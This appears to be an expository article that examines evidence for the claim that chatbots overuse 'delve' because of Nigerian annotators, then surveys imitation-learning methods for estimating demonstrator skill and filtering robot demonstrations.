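In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Nine days after Graham's post, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States, and that AI companies had outsourced training work to Africa, so their chatbots ended up writing "slightly like an African". Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes and disputes this explanation in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*.

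The workers could have passed on "delve" by writing demonstrations or by rating the model's answers. Hern wrote that they had supplied examples of input and output, which would be demonstrations. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024), a blog post about Hern's column, describes workers voting on the best responses, which is rating. Rating can spread "delve" only if the model already uses the word sometimes and the raters tend to prefer answers that contain it.

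For the claim to hold, all of these must be true:

- Chatbots use "delve" more than the text they originally learned from does.
- Nigerians use it more than other English speakers in the relevant kind of writing.
- Nigerians did a substantial share of the writing or rating for the chatbots in question.
- They wrote the word in their answers or preferred answers that contained it, and training passed this on.
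- Annotators from elsewhere would not have had the same effect.

### Twenty-one overused words

Only chatbots' overuse of "delve" is well established. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and listed 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Twenty-one of the 50 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and four forms of "delve", were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

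Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ChatGPT was probably not just repeating its original training text. They also searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no sign that any national variety especially favours these words. However, most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus, so a word as rare as "delve" might appear only a few times in each.

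The next test compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model, also trained on demonstrations and ratings. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable the abstracts were to each version, using per-word entropy (lower means more predictable). The base model scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to it than the human ones. Both versions have the same architecture, which makes the later training a more likely source of the style. The test can't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of ratings, and the scores reflect everything about the abstracts, not only the 21 words.

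Juzek and Ward also tested ratings directly. They recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings of these pairs remained. When the version with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. For the remaining pairs, they chose each version about equally often.

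The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, the experiment came too late to show how annotators reacted before the word became notorious. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words also made some of the abstracts worse.

### A test with mostly African raters

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited people more like the workers in Hern's account. Juzek and Ward first had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-finished abstracts. The version trained to follow instructions used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. Of 32 words that other researchers had flagged as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the instruction-following version. Juzek and Ward consider ratings the most plausible cause, but the instruction-following version had also learned from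 demonstrations.

They then asked 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between paired abstracts written by Llama. In each of the 30 pairs, one abstract contained many of the words that the instruction-following version favoured, and the other contained few. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 usable ratings.

That preference is less certain than the paper suggests. Its main test gives p < 0.01 but treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The very small p-value reported for this analysis comes from testing whether the figure differs from zero, not from 50%.

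A preference this slight could still matter if it is real, because reinforcement learning can greatly amplify small preferences, as the arithmetic for InstructGPT showed. But the experiment can't show whether raters liked "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing any of the original 21 words. It also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the preference comes from the raters' dialect, their age or the task itself, in which hurried people may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

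### Llama before and after a shutdown in Nigeria

Remotasks, a platform the data company Scale AI used to hire online workers, cut off access in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, according to the journalist Jon Gold. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports thousands of closed accounts in African countries.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) uses the shutdown as a natural experiment. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before the shutdown, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after it. If Nigerian annotators had influenced Llama's style, the later stages of training should have pushed Llama 2, but not Llama 3.1, towards Nigerian English.

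This design assumes that Nigerians working for Remotasks helped train Llama 2. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta later bought 49% of the company, but has no record of who did the work. Remotasks also offered many kinds of jobs, including copywriting, media labelling and AI model training (Musau 2024, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*), and work with laser-scanner data from cars (Gold).

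#### Measuring distance from two Englishes

Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same sets of questions, then counted every pair of neighbouring words in the answers, such as "it is". For comparison, Chooi also counted the word pairs in 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and several million words of American English.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much two texts differ. If P and Q are the shares of each word pair in the two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, then

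D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The distance is 0 if both texts use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common. A model's Nigerian lean is its distance from American English minus its distance from Nigerian English, so the lean is larger the closer the model is to Nigerian English relative to American English.

The change in lean from the base version to the chat version shows the effect of the later training. Comparing that change between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gives a difference-in-differences, which cancels out anything that affected both models equally.

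| Model | Distance from American English | Distance from Nigerian English | Nigerian lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The later training increased Llama 2's lean by 0.0033 and reduced Llama 3.1's by 0.0016, which is the direction Hern's claim predicts. However, training moved both models away from both reference texts, and Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian one than from the other. Chooi gives no error bars, so it is unclear whether the 0.0049 difference between the two models' changes is larger than a fresh set of answers would produce by chance.

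Even the base models, which no chatbot annotators had worked on, were closer to the Nigerian text. This suggests that the measure also picks up differences in genre, and Chooi acknowledges that the two reference texts may differ in subject and type of writing. The word pairs that best linked Llama 3.1 to American English included "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which would be common in stories from any country.

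Chooi finds further support in contractions. "It is" and "is not" linked Llama 2 to the Nigerian text, while "it's a" and "it's not" linked Llama 3.1 to the American one. Nigerian schools teach a formal English that avoids contractions, and Chooi argues that a general drift towards formality would have affected both models. But Meta could also have caused this difference by changing the style it asked for.

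#### What happened to "delve"

Word pairs containing "delve" appeared 5 times in the Nigerian text and 22 times in the much larger American one, which makes them about four times as frequent in Nigerian English. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs, so the five pairs may come from only three uses of "delve".

The number of uses of "delve" in the models' answers rose from 1 to 7 between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and from 2 to 12 for Llama 3.1. The chat version of Llama 3.1, released after the shutdown, used the word more than Llama 2's did, the opposite of what we would expect from Hern's claim. The relative increase was larger for Llama 2, but one more "delve" from its base model would have halved it. Chooi draws no firm conclusion from such small numbers.

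A fourfold difference between dialects would also be far too small to explain ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" on its own. In Juzek and Ward's data, the word's four forms together appeared about once per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 218 times per million in ChatGPT's abstracts. If Nigerians had written all of ChatGPT's demonstrations and used the word four times as often as those scientists, a model that copied them faithfully would use it about 4 times per million. Ratings or low-temperature sampling could account for the rest of the increase, but they could equally have amplified a word that came from somewhere else.

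#### What else changed between the models

Chooi's comparison covers everything that happened between the base and chat versions, so it cannot separate written demonstrations from ratings. Meta also changed much more than its annotators, as its papers *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) show:

- **Demonstrations:** For Llama 2, Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations through outside vendors. Most of Llama 3's training answers came from models, with only small amounts of human-curated data.
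- **Ratings:** Llama 2 learned from more than 1.4 million comparisons through a reward model. Llama 3 used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons themselves, and annotators edited some of the preferred answers.
- **Style:** For Llama 3, Meta used written instructions to steer the tone and format of the training answers. It also filtered out excess emojis and exclamation marks and limited overused phrases such as "I apologize".
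- **Size:** Chooi compared a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

*Llama 2* reports that models performed markedly differently depending on which vendor supplied the demonstrations. Changing vendors could therefore alter a model's style regardless of the annotators' nationality.

Any Nigerian influence could also have outlasted the shutdown. Meta could have kept using data from before March 2024, and earlier versions of the model wrote many of Llama 3's training answers. A habit can survive training on such answers, as the first-person style of DeepSeek's R1 did.

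Chooi suggests a sharper test. The shutdown affected Kenya but not the Philippines, another country with many annotators, so Llama 3.1 should have lost any lean towards Kenyan English but kept any lean towards Philippine English.

### Other Englishes and other languages

Ugwuanyi checked how often "delve into" appeared in a large collection of online news from many countries. The phrase was most frequent in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This does not refute Hern directly, because news is not business English. These results would also fit a broader version of the claim, in which "delve" belongs to the formal English that people learn at school in many countries. Annotators from India or the Philippines could then have had the same effect as Nigerians. Among the InstructGPT contractors who answered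 a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

However, annotators may not be free to use their own English at work. Ugwuanyi cites a study of annotators in six countries, including Nigeria, who felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms. Training on ratings can also put a dialect at a disadvantage. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds that reward models are biased against African American Language, which appears to be rare in the public ratings used to train them.

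Dialect is an even less likely explanation for AI vocabulary in general. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's completions of news sentences in each language with the original wording. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Czech, Turkish and Chinese. Nigerian English does not readily explain this, although Juzek notes that preferences learned from English feedback may spread to other languages. "Delve" was not among the ten most overused English words in this test.

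### What would settle the question

Hern's claim is still a plausible guess. The later training probably contributes to chatbots' distinctive vocabulary, but there is little evidence that Nigerians use "delve" unusually often, and none that they wrote or rated enough of any chatbot's training data to spread it. The best evidence for dialect transfer, Chooi's result for Llama 2, concerns overall style and has several other possible explanations.

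A developer could settle the question with records of who wrote, edited or rated each answer, where that person learned English, and which models were trained on that work. It could then check whether Nigerians used "delve" more than other contractors when answering the same prompts. It could also compare how often Nigerian and other raters preferred an answer with "delve" to one without it. A copy of the model saved after training on demonstrations but before training on ratings would show which stage made the word more common. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the Nigerian contributions, and again without an equal amount of other people's work.

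A table of annotators' countries can rule out some explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of ratings, publishes one that lists no Nigerian annotators for general, science or coding questions, and only 0.6% for the multilingual part. A chatbot that overused "delve" after training on those ratings is very unlikely to have learned it from Nigerian raters.

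## Methods that estimate how skilled each demonstrator is

Few datasets include a measure of each demonstrator's skill. A company that hires 50 robot operators knows who recorded each demonstration but usually hasn't measured how good each operator is. Several methods try to estimate skill from the recordings, so that training can rely less on the weaker operators.

Researchers have long estimated annotators' reliability from the labels they give, as REALM does. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* cites a 1979 version of this idea and explains why it is harder to apply to demonstrations. Annotators can label the same items, but two demonstrators may never face the same situation. Each action also changes the situations that follow, and there may be several good actions in a given situation.

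### ILEED: one good policy and random lapses

The paper's method, ILEED, assumes that there is one good policy, π*, and that everyone follows it some of the time. The rest of the time, a demonstrator acts at random. With n possible actions, demonstrator i's policy is

πᵢ(a|s) = eᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + [1 − eᵢ(s)] / n

Here eᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in situation s, from 0 (always acts randomly) to 1 (always follows the good policy π*). For robots, whose movements are continuous, ILEED instead widens the scatter around the good actions as expertise falls. Training adjusts π* and everyone's expertise together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, and the agent then uses π* alone. Fixing every expertise level at 1 would give ordinary behavioural cloning.

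Expertise can depend on the situation:

eᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

The model learns f(s), which lists how much each of several skills matters in situation s, and ωᵢ, which lists how good demonstrator i is at each skill. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

In a worked example from the paper, the good policy chooses three actions 80, 10 and 10% of the time. One demonstrator follows this policy, and the other chooses the actions 40, 30 and 30% of the time. Cloning both equally gives a policy of 60, 20 and 20%. ILEED can model the second demonstrator as someone who follows the good policy one time in seven and otherwise acts at random, which leaves its estimate of the good policy at 80, 10 and 10%.

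These choices are equally consistent with a good policy that always chooses the first action, which the two demonstrators follow 70% and 10% of the time. Other situations can rule out this explanation. In the example, a second situation needs both of the model's skills, and one of its three actions never appears in the recordings. Random lapses would have produced that action occasionally, so both demonstrators must be fully expert there. Since the first demonstrator is poor at one of the two skills, he or she must be much better than 70% at the other. The researchers prove that overlaps of this kind can identify the good policy if the model already knows which skills each situation needs, but in practice it has to learn that too.

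#### Simulated demonstrators

The researchers first tested ILEED on small grid-based games, in which ten simulated demonstrators mixed a trained policy with random moves. In a game about avoiding obstacles, nine of the ten acted randomly 99% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, and behavioural cloning earned 0.18.

ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten demonstrators followed the trained policy 99% of the time. Because the demonstrators were equally skilled, ILEED had no weaker ones to discount, so something else must explain at least part of its advantage in this game. The simulated lapses were also random, as ILEED assumes.

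Only one experiment used expertise that varied with the situation. In the others, a single expertise number per person worked just as well. That one experiment put three games in a row and had three demonstrators, each an expert at one game and almost entirely random at the other two. All three supplied the same amount of data. Averaged across the games, the best demonstrator scored 0.44, cloning 0.10 and ILEED 0.70, so ILEED combined the demonstrators' strengths. ILEED's score fell to 0.19 with one expertise number per person, and to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities.

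ILEED needs data labeled by demonstrator, but *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tested a simplified version without those labels. The researchers trained it on recordings from 20 volunteers, who drove a simulated car and played air hockey with a robot arm, among other tasks. It did worse than the paper's own method, but the researchers note that the missing labels may be the reason.

#### Human demonstrators

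On robomimic's Square task, in which operators fit a nut over a rod, ILEED did as well as or better than BC-RNN with every group of operators. Its advantage, puzzlingly, shrank as the data included more skill groups. Its success rate was about 7 or 8 percentage points higher with data from a single skill group, and 3 or 4 points higher with data from two groups. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

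If ILEED's advantage came from identifying the weaker operators, it should be largest in the most mixed pool. Guo and colleagues later found that operators within one group also differed, and each figure averages only three training runs. But these results do not establish that estimating expertise caused the improvement.

In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ILEED to choose 50 of 150 unlabelled Square demonstrations and added them to 50 known to be good. The resulting policy succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 44% when they chose at random and 66% when they used the true quality labels to choose the best. Their own method, which scores individual demonstrations, also reached 66%, but it had learned from quality labels on another 150 demonstrations. They call estimating expertise without any labels "ill-posed", because equally skilled people can act very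 differently.

Chess allows a more direct check because the players' true ratings are available. The ILEED paper used Lichess endgames with only kings and pawns, and sorted the players into five groups by rating. It treated each group as one demonstrator and did not give ILEED the ratings. ILEED's expertise estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001. The learned policy played badly. By Stockfish's evaluation, it lost the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move, compared with 4.0 for behavioural cloning and 12.3 for random moves.

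#### VILD

VILD, a predecessor of ILEED, estimates how noisily each demonstrator acts. It also infers a reward that the demonstrators' intended actions would earn, then trains the agent in a simulator to maximise that reward, which limits compounding error. Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on ten simulated demonstrators. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored about 4,560, while the best competing method scored about 1,240. VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its noise estimates were less accurate for the least skilled.

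#### When the majority is wrong

Many human mistakes are poorly described as random lapses. Suppose three drivers each reach an empty junction with a stop sign, and the model allows four actions. Driver A always stops fully, while B and C always roll through.

If rolling through is the good policy, B and C are experts and A's stop is a random action with a probability of 1/4, so the three recorded actions have a combined probability of 25%. If stopping is the good policy, B and C are the ones acting at random, and the combined probability is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%. If all three are experts following a blended policy, it is at most 15%. ILEED selects the most probable explanation, so it would learn to roll through and rate A, the only law-abiding driver, as completely unskilled.

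VILD can make the same error because it also treats consistency as skill. To handle consistent mistakes, a method needs another way to tell good actions from bad ones.

### LEOS-IL: guessing who produced each action

LEOS-IL, which Pan, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), allows bad behaviour to be as consistent as good behaviour. It treats each person's data as a mixture of the two:

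ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ_opt(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_sub(s, a)

Here ρᵢ is how often each situation-action pair occurs in demonstrator i's data. ρ_opt and ρ_sub are the corresponding frequencies for optimal and suboptimal behaviour. These are the same for every demonstrator, so demonstrators differ only in their skill αᵢ, the fraction of their data that is optimal.

The data records who took each action but not whether the action was good. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict who took it. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, and 80% of the first person's actions are good (a skill of 0.8) compared with 20% of the second's (a skill of 0.2). For every 100 actions from each, the first person supplies 80 good ones and the second 20, so a good action has a 0.8 probability of coming from the first person, while a bad action has a 0.2 probability.

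If x is the probability that a particular action is good, the probability that it came from the first person is

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

If a classifier is 65% sure that the first person took an action, the action is therefore 75% likely to be good. Pan and colleagues took this conversion from *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (Lu, Lei and colleagues, 2021). In one of that paper's examples, regions have different, known rates of a disease, so a classifier that predicts which region a patient's record came from can also be used to estimate whether the patient is ill.

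#### Estimating skills and scores in turn

Lu and colleagues assumed that the proportions were known, because unlabelled data cannot reveal them without further assumptions. In imitation learning, the proportions are the demonstrators' skills, which nobody knows. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the skills and the quality of each action in turn:

1. Give each demonstrator a random starting skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
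2. Train a scoring network to estimate how likely each action is to be good. The conversion formula turns each score into a guess about who acted, and training makes those guesses more accurate.
3. Label every action with a score above 0.5 as good, and set each person's skill to the share of that person's actions with this label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If everyone ends up with almost the same skill, start again from new random values.
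6. Ask an expert whether a few of the labels are right. If most are wrong, swap "good" and "bad" throughout.

The last step is necessary because the data fit equally well with the labels swapped. In the example, swapping "good" and "bad" changes the skills from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, but it doesn't change anyone's recordings or any guess about who acted. Correctly labeling one action as good or bad would show which version is right, but collecting more data from the same people would not.

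Pan and colleagues normally asked about five actions and found that asking about one worked about as well. One answer is enough only if the network has sorted the chosen action correctly relative to the others. If it sorts 90% of actions correctly, a single randomly chosen action gives the wrong result 10% of the time, while a majority vote of five is wrong less than 1% of the time.

A person may find it easier to compare two demonstrators than to judge the forces on a robot's joints at a single instant. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train a classifier when the only extra information is which of two unlabeled datasets has more positive examples. In imitation learning, that information would be which of two demonstrators is better.

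Neither kind of answer determines the exact skills. The same recordings would also fit skills of 1 and 0 if "good behaviour" meant whatever the first person does, mistakes included. LEOS-IL excludes this by assuming that some recorded actions are certainly good and others certainly bad. Under that definition, if the second person sometimes does each thing the first person does, no action is certainly good or certainly bad. The assumption is reasonable for a smooth grasp and a dropped mug, but less so for small differences in technique.

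#### Practising with the scores as a reward

In the second stage, the agent learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its reward for an action is −log(1 − f), where f is the action's score, so the reward is highest for actions that are almost certainly good.

The scoring network has so far been trained only on situations the demonstrators encountered, so its training continues as the agent explores new ones. It still learns to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action, and it also learns to give the agent's actions low scores. After each round, LEOS-IL reselects the highest-scoring recorded actions and treats them as good.

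Low scores for the agent are appropriate while it performs poorly, but they become misleading as it improves. Pan and colleagues therefore stop updating the list of good actions once the list has stabilized. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, continuing the updates lowered the final score from 6,085 to 2,130.

#### Results with wide and narrow ranges of skill

Pan and colleagues created six simulated demonstrators for each of four tasks by mixing data from a fully trained policy with data from an early, poor version of it. Skill levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in the wide range, where half of all the data was good, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the narrow range, where a tenth was good.

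The table gives average scores at the end of training, which cannot be compared between tasks. In GAIL, the agent practises until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations.

| Task | Skill range | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Wide | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | Narrow | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
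| HalfCheetah | Wide | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | Narrow | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | Wide | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Swimmer | Narrow | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | Wide | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker2d | Narrow | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The two GAIL columns use the same learning method, so comparing them shows how much separating good data from bad can matter. LEOS-IL came close to GAIL trained only on good data, and sometimes beat it, without labels marking which data was good. On HalfCheetah, it still scored well below the best policy in its pool, the fully trained one, which scored 15,948.

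The comparison with ILEED is less fair, because ILEED learns only from the recordings, while LEOS-IL also trains by acting in the environment. In the wide range, ILEED scored lower than the poor policy on three of the four tasks, which suggests that compounding error hurt it badly. ILEED's results also depended on when training stopped. Its best version on Swimmer scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305, but finding that version requires the true scores.

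In the wide range, the first stage sorted more than 99.9% of actions correctly on all four tasks, and its skill estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. In the narrow range, it put the demonstrators in the right order but overrated all of them. On Ant, it estimated skills of 0.15 to 0.25 when the true values were 0.05 to 0.15. On Walker2d, more than half of the actions it labelled as good were bad.

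The difference arises because a good action is nine times as likely as a bad one to have come from the best demonstrator in the wide range, but only 1.6 times as likely in the narrow range. Who took an action is therefore much weaker evidence of its quality in the narrow range. The second stage corrected most of the errors. By the end, between 88 and 99.9% of the actions labelled as good were correctly labelled, depending on the task.

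LEOS-IL may do less well in practice than in these tests, because Pan and colleagues set the length of the list of good actions to the true share of good data, which a developer would not normally know. In the narrow range on Ant, doubling the list's length cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757, while halving it hardly changed the score, so it is safer for a developer who has to guess to guess low.

The conversion formula also needs an expected share of good actions, which the researchers set to 0.5. In the wide range, the network sorted more than 99.9% of Ant's actions correctly at every value they tried from 0.3 to 0.8. In the narrow range, it labeled every action as bad at a value of 0.4, and its accuracy fell to 20% at 0.6.

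### When people differ in more than skill

The six demonstrators all drew on the same good policy and the same bad one, so they differed only in how much they used each. Real people also differ in style, and a classifier uses any difference that helps it predict who acted. If two equally skilled operators grasp mugs differently, one by the handle and the other by the rim, the classifier can tell them apart almost every time. LEOS-IL could then rate one operator as always good and the other as always bad. If an expert approved a single rim grasp, the method would label every handle grasp as a mistake.

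The situation can also reveal who the demonstrator is. If one operator works the night shift, dark images point to that operator, and the skill scores may partly reflect the lighting. With three or more demonstrators, a developer could check for this problem, because the mixture formula requires everyone's data to be a blend of the same two patterns. Pan and colleagues tested only simulated demonstrators, so their results do not show how well human data would meet that requirement.

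LEOS-IL also needs people to differ in skill. If both people in the earlier example had a skill of 0.5, the first person would take half of the good actions and half of the bad ones, so guessing who acted would not help distinguish good actions from bad ones. Hiring only operators who pass the same test could therefore make LEOS-IL less useful, even as it improves the data.

For the same reason, a habit that everyone shares leaves no signal. If two people have skills of 0.8 and 0.2, an action they take equally often gets a score of 0.5, however harmful it is.

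If a habit is common but some demonstrators have it more than others, it does leave a signal, but that signal can be misleading. Suppose an experienced driver rolls through 90% of stop signs and a learner, fresh from lessons, rolls through 60%. Suppose also that LEOS-IL has correctly estimated their skills at 0.8 and 0.2 from the rest of their driving. A rolling stop then has a 0.6 probability of coming from the experienced driver, which converts to a score of 0.67. A full stop has only a 0.2 probability of coming from the experienced driver, which converts to a score of 0, so LEOS-IL would treat stopping fully as certainly bad. Asking an expert about steering or braking would not reveal the error, because those labels are correct.

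## Filtering demonstrations and coaching the people who give them

ILEED and LEOS-IL compare people, so they require each demonstration to be labeled with who recorded it. Developers can instead score each demonstration and train only on the best, as Tesla did with graders who judged them by eye. Automatic scores either estimate how a demonstration affects the trained policy or describe how its movements look. Developers can also coach operators during recording.

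### Estimating a demonstration's effect

Influence functions use a single trained policy to estimate what each demonstration contributes. Measuring this directly requires training the policy again without that demonstration, which takes 200 extra runs for a set of 200 demonstrations.

The method needs a few validation demonstrations that show the behaviour the developer wants. Let L_val be the policy's loss (its prediction error) on them, and ℓ(z) its loss on a training example z. Giving z slightly more weight in training changes the validation loss at the rate

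I(z) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradients (∇) measure how each loss changes with the policy's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the validation loss should change by about −I(z)/n.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the height to which it lifts a mug, and four demonstrations lift it 10, 10, 10 and 30 cm. Training on squared error gives the average, 15 cm. If the validation demonstration lifts the mug 10 cm, the policy's squared error on it is 25. The formula estimates that removing the 30 cm demonstration would lower this error by 37.5, and that removing one of the others would raise it by 12.5. The error would actually fall by 25 in the first case and rise by about 19 in the second. The estimates are rough, but they are good enough to show which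 demonstration to remove.

The method would still favour removing high lifts even if three of the four training demonstrations had them, because the validation demonstration, which is outside the training set, sets the standard. But if the person who recorded the validation demonstration also lifts too high, the method favours keeping high lifts.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, adapt influence functions to robot data in a method called QoQ. To save computation, they leave out H and scale every gradient to length 1. Each training step then gets the score

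score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

where g is the scaled gradient and the maximum is over all validation steps (s′, a′). The score is high if learning the training step would also improve the policy's prediction of some validation step. Using the maximum instead of the average means that a reaching movement does not lose points for being unhelpful for grasping. QoQ then averages the scores within each demonstration and keeps the highest-ranked demonstrations.

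One test used robomimic's 100 successful and 100 deliberately failed demonstrations of placing a can. Using ten successful demonstrations for validation, QoQ selected a set in which 99.4% of the steps came from successful demonstrations. The policy trained on that set succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. When a real robot learned to grasp a banana from 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, the corresponding rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

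These tests mainly show that QoQ can find failures. The researchers kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, and a team that knows which attempts failed can delete them without QoQ. In a more demanding test, the target task was to move a banana, and the pool contained 80 successful demonstrations of moving four other objects. Training on the half that QoQ ranked highest gave a success rate of 93.3%, much better than training on all 80.

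Because errors compound, a low validation loss does not guarantee that a policy will succeed. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each demonstration by its estimated effect on the policy's results. The method runs the policy several times and gives each attempt a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration, it estimates how much that demonstration raised the probability of the actions in each attempt, multiplies this by the attempt's return, and averages over the attempts. A demonstration therefore gains credit for encouraging actions that led to success and loses it for those that led to failure. On robomimic, training on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, produced state-of-the-art diffusion policies.

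### Judging demonstrations by their appearance

Scores based on the look of a movement are cheaper, because they do not require a trained policy. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, make the case for smoothness. Skilled human movement tends to be smooth, while tremor and hesitation add small, rapid changes. They use two measures:

- **Spectral arc length (SAL)** breaks the hand's speed over time into frequencies and penalises a long, jagged spectrum, which many small accelerations produce.
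- **Trajectory-envelope distance (TED)** fits smooth curves to the path and measures how far the hand strays from them. It starts a new curve whenever the gripper makes or loses contact, so that a necessary change of movement does not count against the operator.

On robomimic's two-armed Transport task, a diffusion policy trained on the 50 smoothest demonstrations, as measured by SAL, succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. On a real robot that pushed a block, training on the smoothest 100 of 200 demonstrations, as measured by TED, gave a success rate of 88%, compared with 68% for all 200 and an average of 59% for random sets of 100. Filtering did not help on Square, where the smoothest 50 demonstrations gave 75% with TED and 72% with SAL, compared with 76% for all 300.

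#### An audit with planted defects

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven scorers on simulated demonstrations with known defects. The demonstrations came from a program that picked up an object and carried it to a goal, and Bedi damaged 40% of them. One pool contained subtle defects: shaky actions, a fast tremor, recordings cut to about half their length, and detours made by inserting a reversed piece of the movement. The other pool contained a structural defect, in which the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

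Each detection score in the table is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the scorer tends to rank defective demonstrations higher. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded after the scorer filtered the early-release pool.

| Scorer | What it rewards | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, early release | Policy success, early release |
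|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to other demonstrations, including the arm's path | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | A path close to the dataset's overall pattern | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | Ordinary action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | A certain number of steps | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Entropy | Varied actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
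| Ensemble | A combination of action statistics | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Smoothness | Regular changes in speed | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |

Without filtering, the policy trained on the early-release pool succeeded in 36.0% of attempts, compared with 62.7% for a policy trained only on clean demonstrations. Only filtering with the nearest-neighbour scorer clearly narrowed that gap. Trajectory alignment also detected the defect fairly well, but filtering with it hardly improved the policy.

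Ranking demonstrations by smoothness put those with an early gripper release above clean ones about three times in four. Opening the gripper at the wrong moment doesn't necessarily make the arm's movement less smooth, so a smoothness filter can miss this mistake. Early releases also harm a policy more than tremors do, because they act like a shared habit, while random shaking behaves like individual error.

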